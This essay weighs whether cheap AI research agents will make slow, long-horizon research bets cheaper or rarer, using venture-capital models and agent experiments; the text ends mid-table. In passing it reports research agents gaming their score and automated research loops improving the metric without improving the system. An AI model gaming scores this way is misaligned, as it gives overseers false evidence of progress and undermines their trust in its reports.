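# Will abundant AI research labor make long-horizon research bets cheaper or rarer?

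## What does it cost to keep a slow research direction going?

A long-horizon research bet is a research direction that needs sustained investment before it shows results that justify the spending. Messenger-RNA vaccines, for example, took some thirty years of work before the first ones reached the public in 2020. Such bets are hard to fund and staff because a slow success looks much like a failure for most of its life. Someone has to keep paying, and researchers have to pass up projects that would produce results sooner.

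Much of the money goes to research labor, meaning thinking, coding, analysis and writing. Until recently, people supplied nearly all of it. Research agents, which are AI systems that propose ideas, run experiments and decide what to try next with little human help, now supply a growing part, and they are cheap by the hour. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues put nine agents to work on a problem in AI training for a total of 800 hours, at about $22 an hour. Labor at that price could keep slow directions alive for longer, or it could crowd them out with quick trials. The effect depends largely on how much of a slow direction's cost is labor.

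### Bets, probes and premature abandonment

Suppose a team has an idea for a language model that keeps learning from its conversations after release. The team expects the work to take three years and cost $4 million, and a success would be worth $20 million to the organization funding it. The team starts with a probe, a short, cheap trial meant to show whether the direction deserves more investment. The probe takes six weeks on a small model and costs $100,000. The small model learns a little but forgets a lot, so the team closes the project.

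Abandoning the direction was premature if it would have repaid its full cost, but nobody will ever observe whether it would have. If the idea was hopeless, the team saved $3.9 million by stopping. If the forgetting would have gone away in a larger model, the team gave up a $20 million result because of a test that could not have shown this. The second case is plausible, since Wen and colleagues report that some of their agents' directions mostly failed on the small models in their experiment but might work on more capable ones.

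Still, most early stopping is probably sound. At these prices, continuing makes sense only if the chance of success is above roughly 20%. If a disappointing probe leaves that chance at 10% and a funder has ten such projects, finishing all ten would cost $39 million and produce, on average, one success worth $20 million. The funder is right to stop all ten, even though, on average, one of them would have succeeded and so counts as a premature abandonment in the strict sense. A high rate of early stopping is therefore no evidence of a mistake. Funders stop too often only if the results they lose are worth more than the money they save.

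The threshold also falls as the project gets cheaper. If the same project cost $2 million, a 10% chance of success would be about enough to break even, and at any lower cost the ten closures would be a mistake. So a stopping rule that a lab set when labor was expensive can become too strict as labor gets cheaper.

### Four kinds of cost

The team needs three years and $4 million, of which $2 million is for research labor, $1.2 million for experimental compute and $800,000 for evaluation.

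Labor is the cost that AI changes most directly. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the AI company Anthropic's summary of the nine-agent experiment, says the $22 an hour covers both training models and running the agents, so the labor alone cost somewhat less. At $22 an hour, an agent working 2,000 hours a year costs $44,000, and one working around the clock costs about $193,000. Total spending can still rise steeply, because people use more AI labor when it is cheap. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), in mid-August the median researcher, ranked by agent use, used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices outside customers pay, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. The research organization used 3.1 agent-workdays for each workday of human labor. The value of OpenAI researchers' coding-agent use has recently been doubling roughly every month,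 according to an October estimate in *Data Insights*, a series from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI.

Experimental compute is the computing power that a team spends on running experiments, as distinct from the computing that runs the AI researchers. It is a large expense in AI research, and most of it goes to finding out what works. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that the final training of released models used about 10% of research computing at OpenAI in 2024, 12% at the Chinese company Z.ai and 23% at its competitor MiniMax. The rest went to experiments at various scales, synthetic data, models that the companies never released and other exploration. Even when a company owns its chips, using them for one project means that other projects can't use them. When OpenAI restricted work on one class of models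 in August, its researchers' use of chips for that class fell by 59% in a week, and growth in other work offset about 85% of the drop.

The evaluation budget is the expert time, tests and data available for judging whether a direction is working. It can be larger than the budget for the work itself. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the research questions of two unpublished papers and asked the papers' own authors to grade the agents' work. Each agent used less than half of its $3,000 allowance for AI usage, not counting computing for experiments. The grading took days of work by the few people who knew the question well, which is why the study stopped at two papers.

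Unlike the other three, calendar time may not shrink when workers are added. It depends on a project's serial depth, the number of steps that must wait for earlier steps however many workers there are. If a team has to run twelve experiments of two months each, and each design depends on the previous result, the experiments alone take two years, though agents can shorten the gaps between them. Wen and colleagues avoided most of this problem by choosing models so small that each training run finished in under two hours, which helps explain how their agents got through so much in five days. Many long-horizon bets don't allow experiments that short.

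### What free labor does to the price

Let *s* be the share of a direction's monetary cost that goes to research labor. If labor becomes free and everything else stays the same, the direction will cost 1 − *s* times what it did before. A theory project that is 90% labor would cost a tenth as much. A large training experiment that is 10% labor would still cost 90% as much, and its funder might not notice the saving.

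Real labor shares fall between these extremes. US universities spent $117.6 billion on research in fiscal 2024, of which $51.5 billion, or 44%, went to pay and benefits, according to *Higher education R&D expenditures at institutions in the standard form survey population*, a table from NCSES, the federal government's science statistics center. Pay, stock compensation and temporary staff made up about $450 billion, or 66%, of the $681 billion in research that American companies paid for in 2023, according to NCSES figures. Both shares are probably too low, because contracts and payments to partner institutions also include wages.

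Labor is a much smaller share of research spending at AI companies. Epoch AI took spending figures from the documents that MiniMax and Z.ai published when they went public. MiniMax spent $142 million on research computing and $48 million on staff in the first three quarters of 2025, and Z.ai spent $183 million and $72 million in the first half. Counting only those two items, labor was 25% of spending at MiniMax and 28% at Z.ai. These shares are more likely too high than too low, because the staff figures include people who do no research.

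| Kind of research | Labor share *s* | With free labor, cheaper by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| Theory project (illustration) | 0.90 | 10 |
| US business research, 2023 | 0.66 | 2.95 |
| The continual-learning project (invented) | 0.50 | 2 |
| US university research, fiscal 2024 | 0.44 | 1.78 |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | 0.28 | 1.39 |
| MiniMax, first three quarters of 2025 | 0.25 | 1.34 |
| Large training experiment (illustration) | 0.10 | 1.11 |

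The saving is modest for most of these rows, and smallest in the field that builds the agents. Costs vary widely around these averages. A university's total, for example, includes both mathematicians and particle detectors.

AI labor is not free. If it costs a tenth of what human labor did, rather than nothing, the theory project becomes 5.3 times cheaper instead of 10, while the training experiment becomes 1.10 times cheaper instead of 1.11. The price of an agent-hour therefore matters most in the fields that stand to gain most. The formula also holds the other inputs fixed, but a team with plenty of labor may use some of it to reduce the compute it needs.

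### Cheaper, more numerous, or a larger share

"Will AI help long-horizon research?" combines three questions that can have different answers: whether such bets get cheaper, whether their number rises, and whether their share of all research rises.

Suppose a funder with $40 million spends half on five bets like the team's, at $4 million each, and half on 200 probes at $100,000 each. Then labor becomes free, and a bet costs $2 million. A probe on a small model is mostly coding and analysis, so suppose it was 90% labor and now costs $10,000. The funder moves some money toward probes and buys eight bets for $16 million and 2,400 probes for $24 million. It now funds more bets, but their share of the money has fallen from 50% to 40%, and their share of projects from one in 41 to one in 301. If the funder had cut its spending on bets to $8 million, it would have bought only four, fewer than before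 even though each bet was cheaper.

For someone who wants the discoveries, the number of slow projects probably matters more than their share of all projects. Eight slow projects should yield more than five, however many quick ones are also running. The share matters where projects compete for something that has not grown, such as the attention of the experts who decide what to continue. The number should also count only different directions, because a hundred agents pursuing variants of one idea are closer to one bet than to a hundred. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a finding that research agents explored a narrower range of questions than people do.

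### The two positions

Wen and colleagues write that alignment research, the effort to make AI systems behave as intended, has far more promising directions than researchers. The time researchers spend on well-specified problems leaves less for vaguer and riskier ones. On this optimistic view, slow directions end because someone needs the staff elsewhere, often not because of evidence against the idea. AI agents could relieve the shortage by taking over the well-specified work and freeing people for the risky bets, which wouldn't require the agents to persist with slow projects themselves. Or they could pursue many slow directions at once, at an hourly price low enough that nobody has to choose between them.

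In April 2026 Anthropic suggested that sheer volume might make up for the research taste that agents are often said to lack, meaning an intuitive sense of which ideas will work. Agents might then succeed in directions that researchers with good taste "might otherwise have given up on." The suggestion is based on an experiment in which agents could measure each idea against a single score as often as they liked, and Anthropic says it chose the problem because it was unusually well suited to automation. A long-horizon bet is close to the opposite case, since it has no good score to show for a long time. The experiment makes it look affordable to keep a slow direction going, but it is weaker evidence that agents would persist at the right times.

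On the pessimistic view, long-horizon bets get cheaper, but quick probes get cheaper still. In the funder's example, a bet used to cost as much as 40 probes. With free labor it costs as much as 200, because labor made up a larger share of a probe's cost. Each year spent on a slow direction then means giving up five times as many quick trials, several of which would have results by the next budget meeting. People also still do most of the judging. At OpenAI, they decide which ideas and results to pursue, and high-level planning makes up a minimal fraction of what the agents write. OpenAI also expects the least automatable tasks to become the important bottlenecks, and says that compute may hold back progress more as other constraints ease. A slow project repeatedly needs both human judgment and compute, and it would have to compete for them with many quick projects.

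Abundant labor also doesn't guarantee that agents will be patient. Kirgis and colleagues tested two agents that had six days per paper. Both dropped their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours, after tests on small datasets that they had made up or picked by hand. Two papers are a small sample, and six days is hardly a long horizon. But neither agent was short of labor or money when it dropped those aims, which is some evidence against the view that slow directions end mainly for lack of labor.

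## Why might cheap probes crowd out patient research?

Cheaper probes lower the cost of slow projects too, but they could still harm slow research through competition for money. A project that gives a clear answer early gains more from a cheap probe than one that doesn't, so a funder with a limited budget may move money toward it. Economists have studied this effect in venture capital, where investors buy shares in young companies and pay in stages. *Cost of Experimentation and the Evolution of Venture Capital* (Ewens, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2018) describes the effect with a two-stage model, then examines what investors did after cloud computing made internet companies cheaper to start.

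### The value of being able to stop

An investor in the model first pays *X* for an early experiment, such as a prototype, which brings good news with probability *p*. The investor then chooses whether to pay *Y* for a second stage, which returns *V* if the company succeeds and nothing if it fails. The chance of success is *g* after good news and *b* after bad news. Ewens and colleagues look at companies for which continuing makes money after good news (*gV* > *Y*) and loses money after bad news (*bV* < *Y*). The investor stops whenever the news is bad, so the first stage is worth paying for if

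*p*(*gV* − *Y*) > *X*

The abandonment option is the value of being able to stop after an early result. It can be large because investors are bad at predicting which companies will succeed. *Financing Entrepreneurial Experimentation* (Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2015) describes a successful venture capital firm whose partners scored each deal when they first invested. The correlation between those scores and the companies' later performance was 0.1, and nearly 60% of the investments returned less than the firm had put in.

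They also give the example of a startup that needs $11 million and has a 1% chance of being worth $1 billion. An investor who pays the whole sum at once loses $1 million on average. Now suppose an experiment can show whether the startup's chance is really 10% or zero, and it has a one-in-ten chance of showing 10%. The investor spends the $11 million only if it does, when the startup is worth $100 million on average, and so gains $89 million on average in those cases. Since that happens one time in ten, the experiment is worth up to $8.9 million, even though the startup's overall chance of success is still 1%.

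When an early experiment gets cheaper, investors can afford to run it on less promising companies. In an example from Ewens and colleagues, the experiment costs $4 million, the next stage costs $10 million, and a company that gets good news from the experiment has a 40% chance of selling for $100 million. Good news is then worth $30 million to the investor, who needs at least a 13.3% chance of it to justify the experiment. If the experiment costs $2 million, a 6.7% chance is enough. Investors therefore fund more companies, and they stop funding a larger fraction of them because good news is rarer among the additional ones.

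### A quick project and a slow one

Suppose two research projects each have a second stage that costs $1 million, and each pays $8 million if it succeeds. The quick project has a 10% chance of success, and its probe reveals whether it will succeed. The slow project has a 20% chance, but its probe reveals nothing about the outcome. The team still has to run the slow project's probe because the second stage builds on that work.

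Suppose the cost of a probe falls from 0.5 to 0.05. Before the fall, the funder of a quick project spends 0.5 on a probe and, one time in ten, spends 1 more and collects 8. On average, this funder spends 0.6 and collects 0.8, for a net return of 0.2, or 0.33 per unit spent. The funder of a slow project spends 1.5 every time and collects 1.6 on average, for a net return of only 0.07 per unit spent.

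| | Probe costs 0.5 | Probe costs 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Quick project: average spending | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| Quick project: average net return | 0.20 | 0.65 |
| Quick project: net return per unit spent | 0.33 | 4.33 |
| Slow project: average spending | 1.50 | 1.05 |
| Slow project: average net return | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Slow project: net return per unit spent | 0.07 | 0.52 |
| Quick project's lead | 5 times | 8.3 times |

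The cheaper probe saves 0.45 on either project, but the quick project's return improves far more because probes made up 83% of its average cost and only 33% of the slow project's. Most of the slow project's cost is in stage two, which the funder always has to pay for because any sign of failure comes too late to avoid it.

For the slow project to match the quick project's return, a slow success would have to be worth 10 when probes are expensive and 28 when they are cheap. If the slow team can skip the uninformative probe and go straight to stage two, the slow project returns 0.6 per unit whatever probes cost. That is more than the quick project returns when probes are expensive, but far less than it returns when they are cheap.

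Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2013), in *Innovation and the Financial Guillotine*, measure the information in an experiment by how much a project's expected value differs between a good result and a bad one. By that measure, the quick project's probe scores 8 and the slow project's scores zero. A probe that reveals a little may be no more useful than one that reveals nothing. Suppose instead that a good result raises the slow project's chance of success to 25% and a bad one lowers it to 15%. Even at 15%, the expected payoff is 1.2, which is more than stage two costs, so the funder continues either way.

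### How much of the budget is left for slow projects

A funder with a fixed budget and many possible projects does best, on average, by first funding those with the highest return per dollar. It therefore reaches a slow project only after it has funded every quick one that returns more per dollar.

Suppose the budget is 30 and there are 40 quick projects. With expensive probes, the quick projects cost 24 on average, leaving 6 for four slow projects. With cheap probes, the same 40 cost 6, leaving 24 for 22 slow projects. Slow research therefore gains a lot from cheap probes if the supply of good quick projects stays the same. But if the supply grows to 200, quick projects use up the whole budget and slow research gets nothing.

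The supply of good quick projects probably grows, because cheap probes turn long shots into good investments. When a probe cost 0.5, a quick project needed a 7.7% chance of success to offer a better return than the slow project. When a probe costs 0.05, the quick project needs only a 1.2% chance. A funder who ranks projects by expected return will prefer an idea with a one-in-80 chance to a slow project with a one-in-five chance, as long as the idea can fail quickly. Research agents can propose plenty of such ideas, but if many are variants of each other, funders will run out of good quick projects sooner.

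Projects without an informative early test lose out in this ranking, and they aren't always the long or expensive ones. In Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf's $11 million example, an $8.9 million experiment is worth running only if the second stage costs no more than $11 million. If the experiment costs $5.5 million, the second stage can cost up to $45 million. They see the same effect in nuclear energy, where a test reactor can cost up to $4 billion. Simulating a reactor's interior on a computer has become cheap enough for startups to test a new design before building it, and Bill Gates, who invested in the nuclear startup TerraPower, credits advances in supercomputing for the revival of such companies. A cheap probe can therefore make a patient project possible, if the funder can learn something from it about how the project will end.

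### Venture capital after cloud computing

Before 2006, an internet startup had to buy enough equipment for the customers it hoped to have. In 2006, Amazon began renting out computing power in small amounts, so a startup could test its idea first and pay for more capacity if customers came. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf cite industry estimates that the cost of first testing an internet business fell from $5 million to less than $50,000 in a decade. Costs fell much less in other fields. Paul Graham, a founder of the startup investor Y Combinator, said in 2008 that it had funded no biotech startups, because those were still expensive to start.

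Ewens and colleagues used this difference between fields to measure the effect of cheaper experiments. They collected data on the first early-stage funding rounds of 8,961 US startups between 2002 and 2010, which involved 2,815 investors. They identified eight sectors that cloud computing was likely to help, such as software, retail and consumer information services, partly by checking how often companies described themselves with words like "online" or "web". All other sectors, including drugs, semiconductors and energy, served as the comparison group. They used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in the eight sectors after 2005 with the change in the others over the same years. Anything that affected both groups equally, such as a general rise in funding, cancels out.

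First rounds in the exposed sectors became about 20% smaller relative to those in other sectors, with estimates from 15% to 27% depending on the controls. That is far less than the hundredfold drop that industry observers described, partly because the exposed sectors also contained companies that had little use for the cloud. Ewens and colleagues found no detectable difference between the two groups in the total capital that surviving companies had raised by the third year after the first round. Investors had postponed the large expenses until they knew more, and companies that did well still needed the money.

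Investors also stopped funding companies more often, as the model predicts. When the investor had made at least three investments before 2006, a company in an exposed sector became 5.2 percentage points less likely to raise another round or be sold, and 5.4 points more likely to fail. Across all investors, both effects were smaller and statistically indistinguishable from zero, so this evidence is weaker than the evidence that rounds shrank. The established investors also became about 21% less likely to take a board seat in the first round. Ewens and colleagues call the new approach "spray and pray", an industry phrase for putting a little money and not much attention into many startups.

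Many of the new startups were probably long shots that nobody would have tried at the old price, and investors planned to close most of them early, so the extra failures don't necessarily mean that investors were backing worse companies. If investors had simply lowered their standards, good news would have raised a company's value by about as much as before. Good news about long shots would have been more surprising and raised their value more. In the exposed sectors, companies that reached a second funding round rose in value between rounds by nearly 20% more than expected from the comparison group. Founders there also became younger and less likely to have started a company before.

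### Share and count

Slower fields lost share, according to Ewens and colleagues, who conclude that the change reduced the relative share of complex technologies, where early experiments cost more and reveal less. But the number of startups in the comparison sectors went up. Their counts of startups by industry give these annual averages:

| Sector | First rounds a year, 2002–2005 | First rounds a year, 2006–2010 | Share of all first rounds |
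|---|---|---|---|
| Eight sectors exposed to the cloud | 385 | 721 | 52% → 60% |
| All other sectors | 352 | 472 | 48% → 40% |
| of which biopharmaceuticals | 87 | 113 | 12% → 9% |
| of which medical devices | 73 | 103 | 10% → 9% |
| of which semiconductors | 44 | 19 | 6% → 2% |
| of which renewable energy | 9 | 43 | 1% → 4% |

The share of drug startups fell by about a fifth, from 11.8% to 9.4%, while their number rose by about 30%. Ewens and colleagues also checked whether venture funds that specialized in the unexposed sectors had become fewer or raised less money, and found no sign of either. The pessimistic argument holds only if the budget is fixed, but more money came in during these years, so investors could fund the new quick projects without taking money from the slow ones.

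The shift was probably also smaller in money than in number of rounds, because rounds in the exposed sectors had shrunk. First-round money grew by roughly 50% in the exposed sectors and 45% in the others, according to a crude calculation that multiplies the number of first rounds by the estimated change in their size. Patient fields may therefore be able to lose a good part of their share of projects while keeping nearly all of their share of the money.

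The sectors are also only a rough stand-in for fast and slow research. The comparison group includes food and drink companies as well as drug developers. Renewable energy startups became almost five times as common, which cloud computing can hardly explain. Semiconductor startups fell by more than half. That decline could be crowding out, but the study doesn't test individual sectors, and chip companies may have had other troubles. The data stop in 2010, too early to show whether slow fields lost ground later. A rising count also doesn't show that slow fields got enough money. Lerner and Nanda (2020), in *Venture Capital's Role in Financing Innovation*, are still concerned about the "very narrow band" of innovations that suit venture investors.

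Something similar seems to be happening with generative AI. *Generative AI and Entrepreneurship* (Gupta, Qian and colleagues, 2026) finds that venture capital shifted toward smaller and more frequent investments after the release of ChatGPT. Among investors concentrated in the most affected industries, first rounds are about 12% smaller and the number of investments is about 8% higher, according to *Generative AI is changing how startups scale*, a summary of the research by UNC's Kenan-Flagler Business School. Together those figures imply that each investor put slightly less money into first rounds, so the additional bets didn't need a larger budget. *Prompted to Start* (Bena, Bian and Giannetti, 2026) finds 20% more startup formation in industries more exposed to the technology. These results fit the prediction that cheap experiments lead to more and smaller bets. The cloud study gives better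 evidence on whether slow projects lose out as a result.

### From investors to a research lab

Cloud computing made it cheaper to start a company but did little to the cost of building a large one, whereas AI labor can lower the cost of every stage. If the cost of stage two in the worked example also falls, from 1 to 0.5, the slow project's return rises from 0.52 to 1.91 per unit and the quick project's rises from 4.33 to 7. The quick project's return is then 3.7 times the slow project's, a smaller lead than when everything was expensive. But if stage two is mostly computing, its cost will stay close to the old level, and the lab will be in much the same position as the venture investors.

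A lab also differs from a market in having one owner. A startup that one investor turns down can go to another, and after 2006 many new investors arrived with their own money. When a lab drops a research direction, no one else inside the lab can fund it, and the lab's supply of chips doesn't grow just because there are more good ideas. Crowding out is therefore more likely in a lab than it was in venture capital, at least in the short run.

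A slow project has to survive several rounds of budgeting, and in each one it may compete with new quick projects that have recent results. Venture investors call a version of this problem financing risk, the danger that a healthy company will be unable to raise its next round. According to Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, investors can protect a company by giving it more money at the start, but they then lose some of their ability to stop funding it. Financing risk hurts the most novel companies most, because the option to stop is most valuable for them. In earlier work on startups first funded between 1984 and 2004, the same two economists found that the companies investors backed when money was plentiful were more novel. Those companies failed more often, but the ones that went public were worth more and held patents that were cited more often.

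Still, a single owner has some advantages. A lab keeps whatever it learns from a failed probe, and it can shelve a project and resume it later, which is hard to do with a company that has closed. Its managers can also reserve part of the budget for slow work, but they can't easily make the reservation binding. The lab always keeps the right to stop because, as Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf put it, "corporations cannot write contracts with themselves." They add that, in practice, bureaucracy often makes large companies slow to end projects. That slowness wastes money, but it probably also protects some projects that deserve to continue.

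### Researchers who don't mind being stopped

Some investors promise to keep funding a company after bad news, or build a reputation for doing so, to attract founders, who hate having their companies closed. In the model from *Innovation and the Financial Guillotine*, the founder gives the investor a larger share of the company in return for this promise. The arrangement makes sense only if being shut down would hurt the founder by more than the investor expects to lose by continuing.

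Suppose bad news leaves a project with a 10% chance of success. Stage two costs 1 and pays 0.8 on average, so continuing loses 0.2. If being stopped would hurt the founder as much as losing 0.3, both sides can gain from an agreement to continue. If the founder doesn't mind being stopped, no agreement can improve on letting the investor continue only when it is profitable.

Cheaper experiments can weaken funders' promises to continue a project, even when founders feel as strongly as ever. *Entrepreneurship and the Cost of Experimentation* (Ewens, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2013) presents an early draft of the cloud study's model, which holds a project's total cost fixed and makes its first stage cheaper. More of the cost then falls in the second stage, so stopping after the first saves more, and some projects move from funders who promise to continue to funders who don't.

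Promising to continue projects also makes funders more cautious about which ones they start. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf compare two doctoral programs. By their account, Chicago cuts many students after the general exams, while MIT graduates most of those it admits. They argue that Chicago should therefore take more unconventional applicants, since it can correct its mistakes. A lab that promised never to stop a project early would have a similar reason to choose safe projects, so its patient funding might go to work that hardly needed it.

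As far as anyone knows, an AI researcher loses nothing when its project closes. If so, funders in the model no longer have a reason to commit, and they will immediately end every project that looks unprofitable after its probe. This is an improvement in the model, because funders continued at a loss only to spare the founder. Probes could also become more reliable, because an agent with nothing at stake would lack the reason that founders who want to keep going have to present weak results as progress. But the people who direct the agents may still have careers and reputations tied to a research direction, so some pressure to continue would probably remain.

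The slow project in the worked example would survive the change. Because its probe reveals nothing, its expected payoff of 1.6 is still more than stage two costs, and even a funder who has promised nothing would continue. Projects are in danger when their early results look bad for reasons that matter less later, like the continual-learning idea that might have worked in a larger model. The economists' model assumes that the funder's probabilities are right. If the funder gives a project a 10% chance of success but the true chance is 15%, continuing would gain 0.2 on average instead of losing 0.2, so stopping is a mistake. A stubborn founder sometimes rescues such a project, though stubborn founders also prolong many hopeless ones. If the work is done by agents that stop as soon as they are told to, the project's survival depends entirely on whether the funder has interpreted the probe correctly.

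## Why might tireless AI researchers keep more slow directions alive?

The optimistic argument about AI labor is partly that agents are so cheap, and so unaffected by slow progress, that funders will have less reason to stop a slow direction. It also relies on the possibility of restarting a stopped project later, which reduces the harm when a funder misreads a probe.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner estimate in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* that one of their agents costs roughly $4 an hour to run, not counting the computing for its experiments. They paid human researchers $150 an hour. At those rates, 2,000 hours of work on a slow direction would cost $300,000 with a person and $8,000 with an agent. An agent may get less done in an hour than an experienced researcher, but a lab could put one agent on each of 37 slow directions for the price of one person.

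Slow directions also lose researchers for reasons other than money. A doctoral student has to finish a thesis within a few years, and an untenured professor needs publications before the tenure decision. Both take a risk by working on something that may produce no results for a decade, and even researchers with secure jobs get bored or discouraged. AI agents don't have these reasons to leave, but the managers who decide whether the work continues still have deadlines.

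### Pausing instead of abandoning

The continual-learning project from earlier shows how much a restart can be worth. After its disappointing probe, the project has only a 10% chance of a $20 million success, so it isn't worth another $3.9 million. Suppose a larger model will be available in two years, and repeating the probe on it for $100,000 would reveal whether the idea works. The team would then spend the $3.9 million only in the one case in ten where it does, and gain $16.1 million. Ignoring the cost of waiting, shelving the project and testing it again is worth about $1.5 million on average, compared with nothing if the team closes it for good.

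That gain depends on how hard it is to restart the project. If the original researchers have left, and a new team would have to spend more than $1.5 million rebuilding the code and relearning what went wrong, the lab is better off dropping the idea. If agents can resume from a good record in a few days, the lab should keep the idea for later. Someone also has to remember to run the second probe, or the project is effectively abandoned.

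Published papers are a poor record for this purpose. Liu, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *The Last Human-Written Paper*, point out that papers leave out failed experiments and rejected ideas, so other groups run into the same dead ends. They also found that 23 machine-learning papers fully specified only 45% of the 8,921 requirements for reproducing them. Agents produce a written trace of nearly everything they do, so keeping a complete record takes little extra work. When Liu and colleagues gave agents a structured research record in place of a paper and its code, their success rate in reproducing results rose from 57% to 64%.

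A fuller record can also do harm. On five open-ended research tasks, records of earlier failures helped agents progress faster but could keep a capable agent from trying anything outside the earlier attempts. A shelved project is especially prone to this because its log consists largely of reasons to give up.

Agents can even get stuck repeating an earlier decision to stop. *Stateless Language Agents* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which a system called CORAL tried to speed up a piece of code for graphics chips. Its agents found their last improvement after 231 million tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes, but the run went on to a billion. In 98% of the last 1,500 sessions, the agents ran no tools. They declared their solutions optimal and waited, despite prompts to continue. CORAL restarts each agent from its own earlier conversation, which already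 contained the decision to stop, so the agent mostly repeated it.

The system that Zhang and colleagues built avoids this by discarding the conversations. Ordinary software keeps the candidate solutions and their measured results, and every agent starts fresh. An "Advisor" agent reads a summary of the evidence and assigns experiments to "Workers", each of which can keep improving its own candidate even while it trails the best one. On each of four long programming tasks, the system was behind its strongest rival after a quarter of the budget but finished ahead, by about five points on average. A funder who kept only the leader at the quarter mark would have dropped the eventual winner every time. Each system had only one run per task, so luck may explain part of the difference. The tasks also had automatic scores, which a shelved research direction often lacks. Still, the results suggest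 that a lab should save a project's code, data and measurements, but be wary of giving the next agent the old argument for quitting.

### Nine agents and 800 hours

Much of the evidence that cheap labor can rescue unpromising directions comes from the experiment by Wen and colleagues. Their agents worked on weak-to-strong supervision, which means training a strong model using only a weaker model's judgments. This stands in for people supervising AI systems smarter than themselves. In the main task, the weak model judged which of two chatbot replies was better, and the strong model had to learn from those judgments, some of which were wrong.

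The score is the "performance gap recovered":

(trained strong model − weak teacher) ÷ (strong model trained on correct answers − weak teacher)

Suppose the weak teacher is right 60% of the time, and the strong model would be right 80% of the time if it were trained on correct answers. A method that gets the strong model to 70% recovers half the gap, so it scores 0.5.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best score was 0.23, which would bring the strong model in the example to 64.6%. The nine agents, running Claude Opus 4.6, reached 0.97, or 79.4%, within five days for about $18,000, including computing.

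The agents worked 800 hours, several times what two people can work in a week, so the comparison is better evidence about how much work a lab can afford than about skill per hour. At $150 an hour, 800 hours of human work would have cost $120,000, excluding computing. The agents' best method also worked on two kinds of data they had not optimized for, scoring 0.94 on math and 0.47 on coding. However, the agents sometimes gamed the score, and one of their best methods gave no clear gain on a larger production model.

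For slow research, the most encouraging result is that the agents succeeded in many directions that Wen and colleagues had expected to fail. A lab with only human researchers would probably have spent little or nothing on those. The agents also used some methods that people might not have thought of. In one that the researchers call "alien", the agent measured how well each of the teacher's judgments fit the strong model's internal representations of similar examples, then trained on the best-fitting half. It scored 0.75. So experts can be too pessimistic about a direction, and at $22 an hour a lab can afford to check. But Wen and colleagues don't say how many directions failed as expected, so a funder can't use the experiment to estimate how often overruling the experts would be worthwhile.

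### Dropping ideas while keeping the direction

Part of the agents' success may come from examining failures more carefully. Wen and colleagues compare their agents with evolutionary search, which scores a pool of ideas, then selects and modifies them by score. Suppose an idea gets a negative score because the training updates became too large and wrecked the model. Evolutionary search might drop the whole direction, but an agent could find the cause in the training log, change the settings and rerun the experiment, perhaps with a strong result.

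In the investor's model, reading the log makes the probe more informative. The funder needs to know whether the idea failed or the experiment did, but doesn't need to be more patient. Zhang and colleagues' system makes the same distinction, recording crashes separately from experiments that ran properly but brought no improvement. A human researcher can read logs too, but when that time costs $150 an hour, it's tempting to move on instead.

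The same team found that persistence can be wasteful. When they had Claude write a large pool of specific research ideas in advance, the agents made much less progress. The pool leaned heavily toward a few approaches, and many ideas that sounded well-founded did not work. The agents kept using computing on these ideas when they would otherwise have moved on after the first bad results. A fixed workflow, from proposal to plan to code to full training, also did worse than no workflow. Agents that could choose their own steps ran quick tests that needed little computing, then ran full training only if the idea's premise held up. These lessons, like the comparison with evolutionary search, come from development runs that the team did not validate at full scale.

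The agents therefore did best when they had a broad direction and could freely drop ideas within it. An agent whose direction is to reweight the training data can try one scheme after another and still be working on reweighting at the end of the week. On this evidence, small experiments help a slow direction survive, because each failure uses so few resources that the agent can fail many times and continue. But the training runs in this experiment were short, and each ended in a score. A direction that needs a year of building before its first meaningful test can't survive in the same way, so someone would have to commit to it in advance.

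Agents that never tire can also keep searching long after nothing is left to find. Chen and colleagues had twelve agents spend a week trying to make a large open model safer, with eight high-end chips for each agent. The agents submitted their best method 80 hours before the end, then submitted 112 more, none of them better, while tying up 96 chips. A bored human team might have stopped sooner, which would have been the right decision in this case.

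### Do many agents mean many directions?

Agents are cheap enough for a lab to run hundreds, but they may all choose the same few directions. When Wen and colleagues ran a team of nine without assigned directions, the agents soon concentrated on a few approaches, such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own answers. This team still scored almost three times as high as the two people, according to Anthropic, but made much less progress than the team with assigned directions. Those assignments were deliberately vague. For example, one agent was told to use interpretability tools, which examine a model's inner workings, and another was told to reweight the data.

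Assigned starting points looked less effective in an August 2026 follow-up. Chen and colleagues had teams of five agents train a small model to resist jailbreaks, prompts designed to get a model to comply with harmful requests. Teams started with five different ideas from human researchers, one shared idea, or none, with seven runs for each condition. The researchers sorted every proposed method into one of eight families and measured how evenly the agents spread across them. Early on, teams with five ideas were about as diverse as if they had used 3.7 families equally, compared with 2.8 for teams with one idea. The difference disappeared within about 20 methods. In the second half of the runs, all three kinds of team were down to the equivalent of 1.3 families, and the teams without human ideas finished with the highest average score.

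The two experiments differ in ways that could explain this. The first compared only one team of each kind, so chance may have played a larger part. It also assigned broad directions, while the second assigned specific ideas and told the agents to drop them if something else clearly did better. If agents can drop an assignment, it probably won't keep a slow direction alive for long, because something else is usually doing better.

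Converging was not obviously a mistake for the agents' own task, since teams that explored more widely did not score higher across the ten alignment failures that Chen and colleagues studied. On sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, 98% of the proposed methods used the same basic technique from the literature. *Beneath the Diff* (2026) describes a less healthy kind of convergence, in which automated research loops narrow to the kinds of edit that reliably improve the score, sometimes without improving the underlying system. In both cases, agents first abandon the directions that take a long time to improve the score.

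Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, looked for the same narrowing across science. They had five agent designs and five language models generate 219,655 research ideas in 155 areas, from oocyte maturation to offshore wind power. Each batch of ideas started from five published papers, and most of the designs could search for more papers. All the designs included instructions to be novel. Tang and Yang compared the ideas with papers written by people, using software that places texts on similar subjects close together.

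| Measure | AI ideas | Human papers | Difference |
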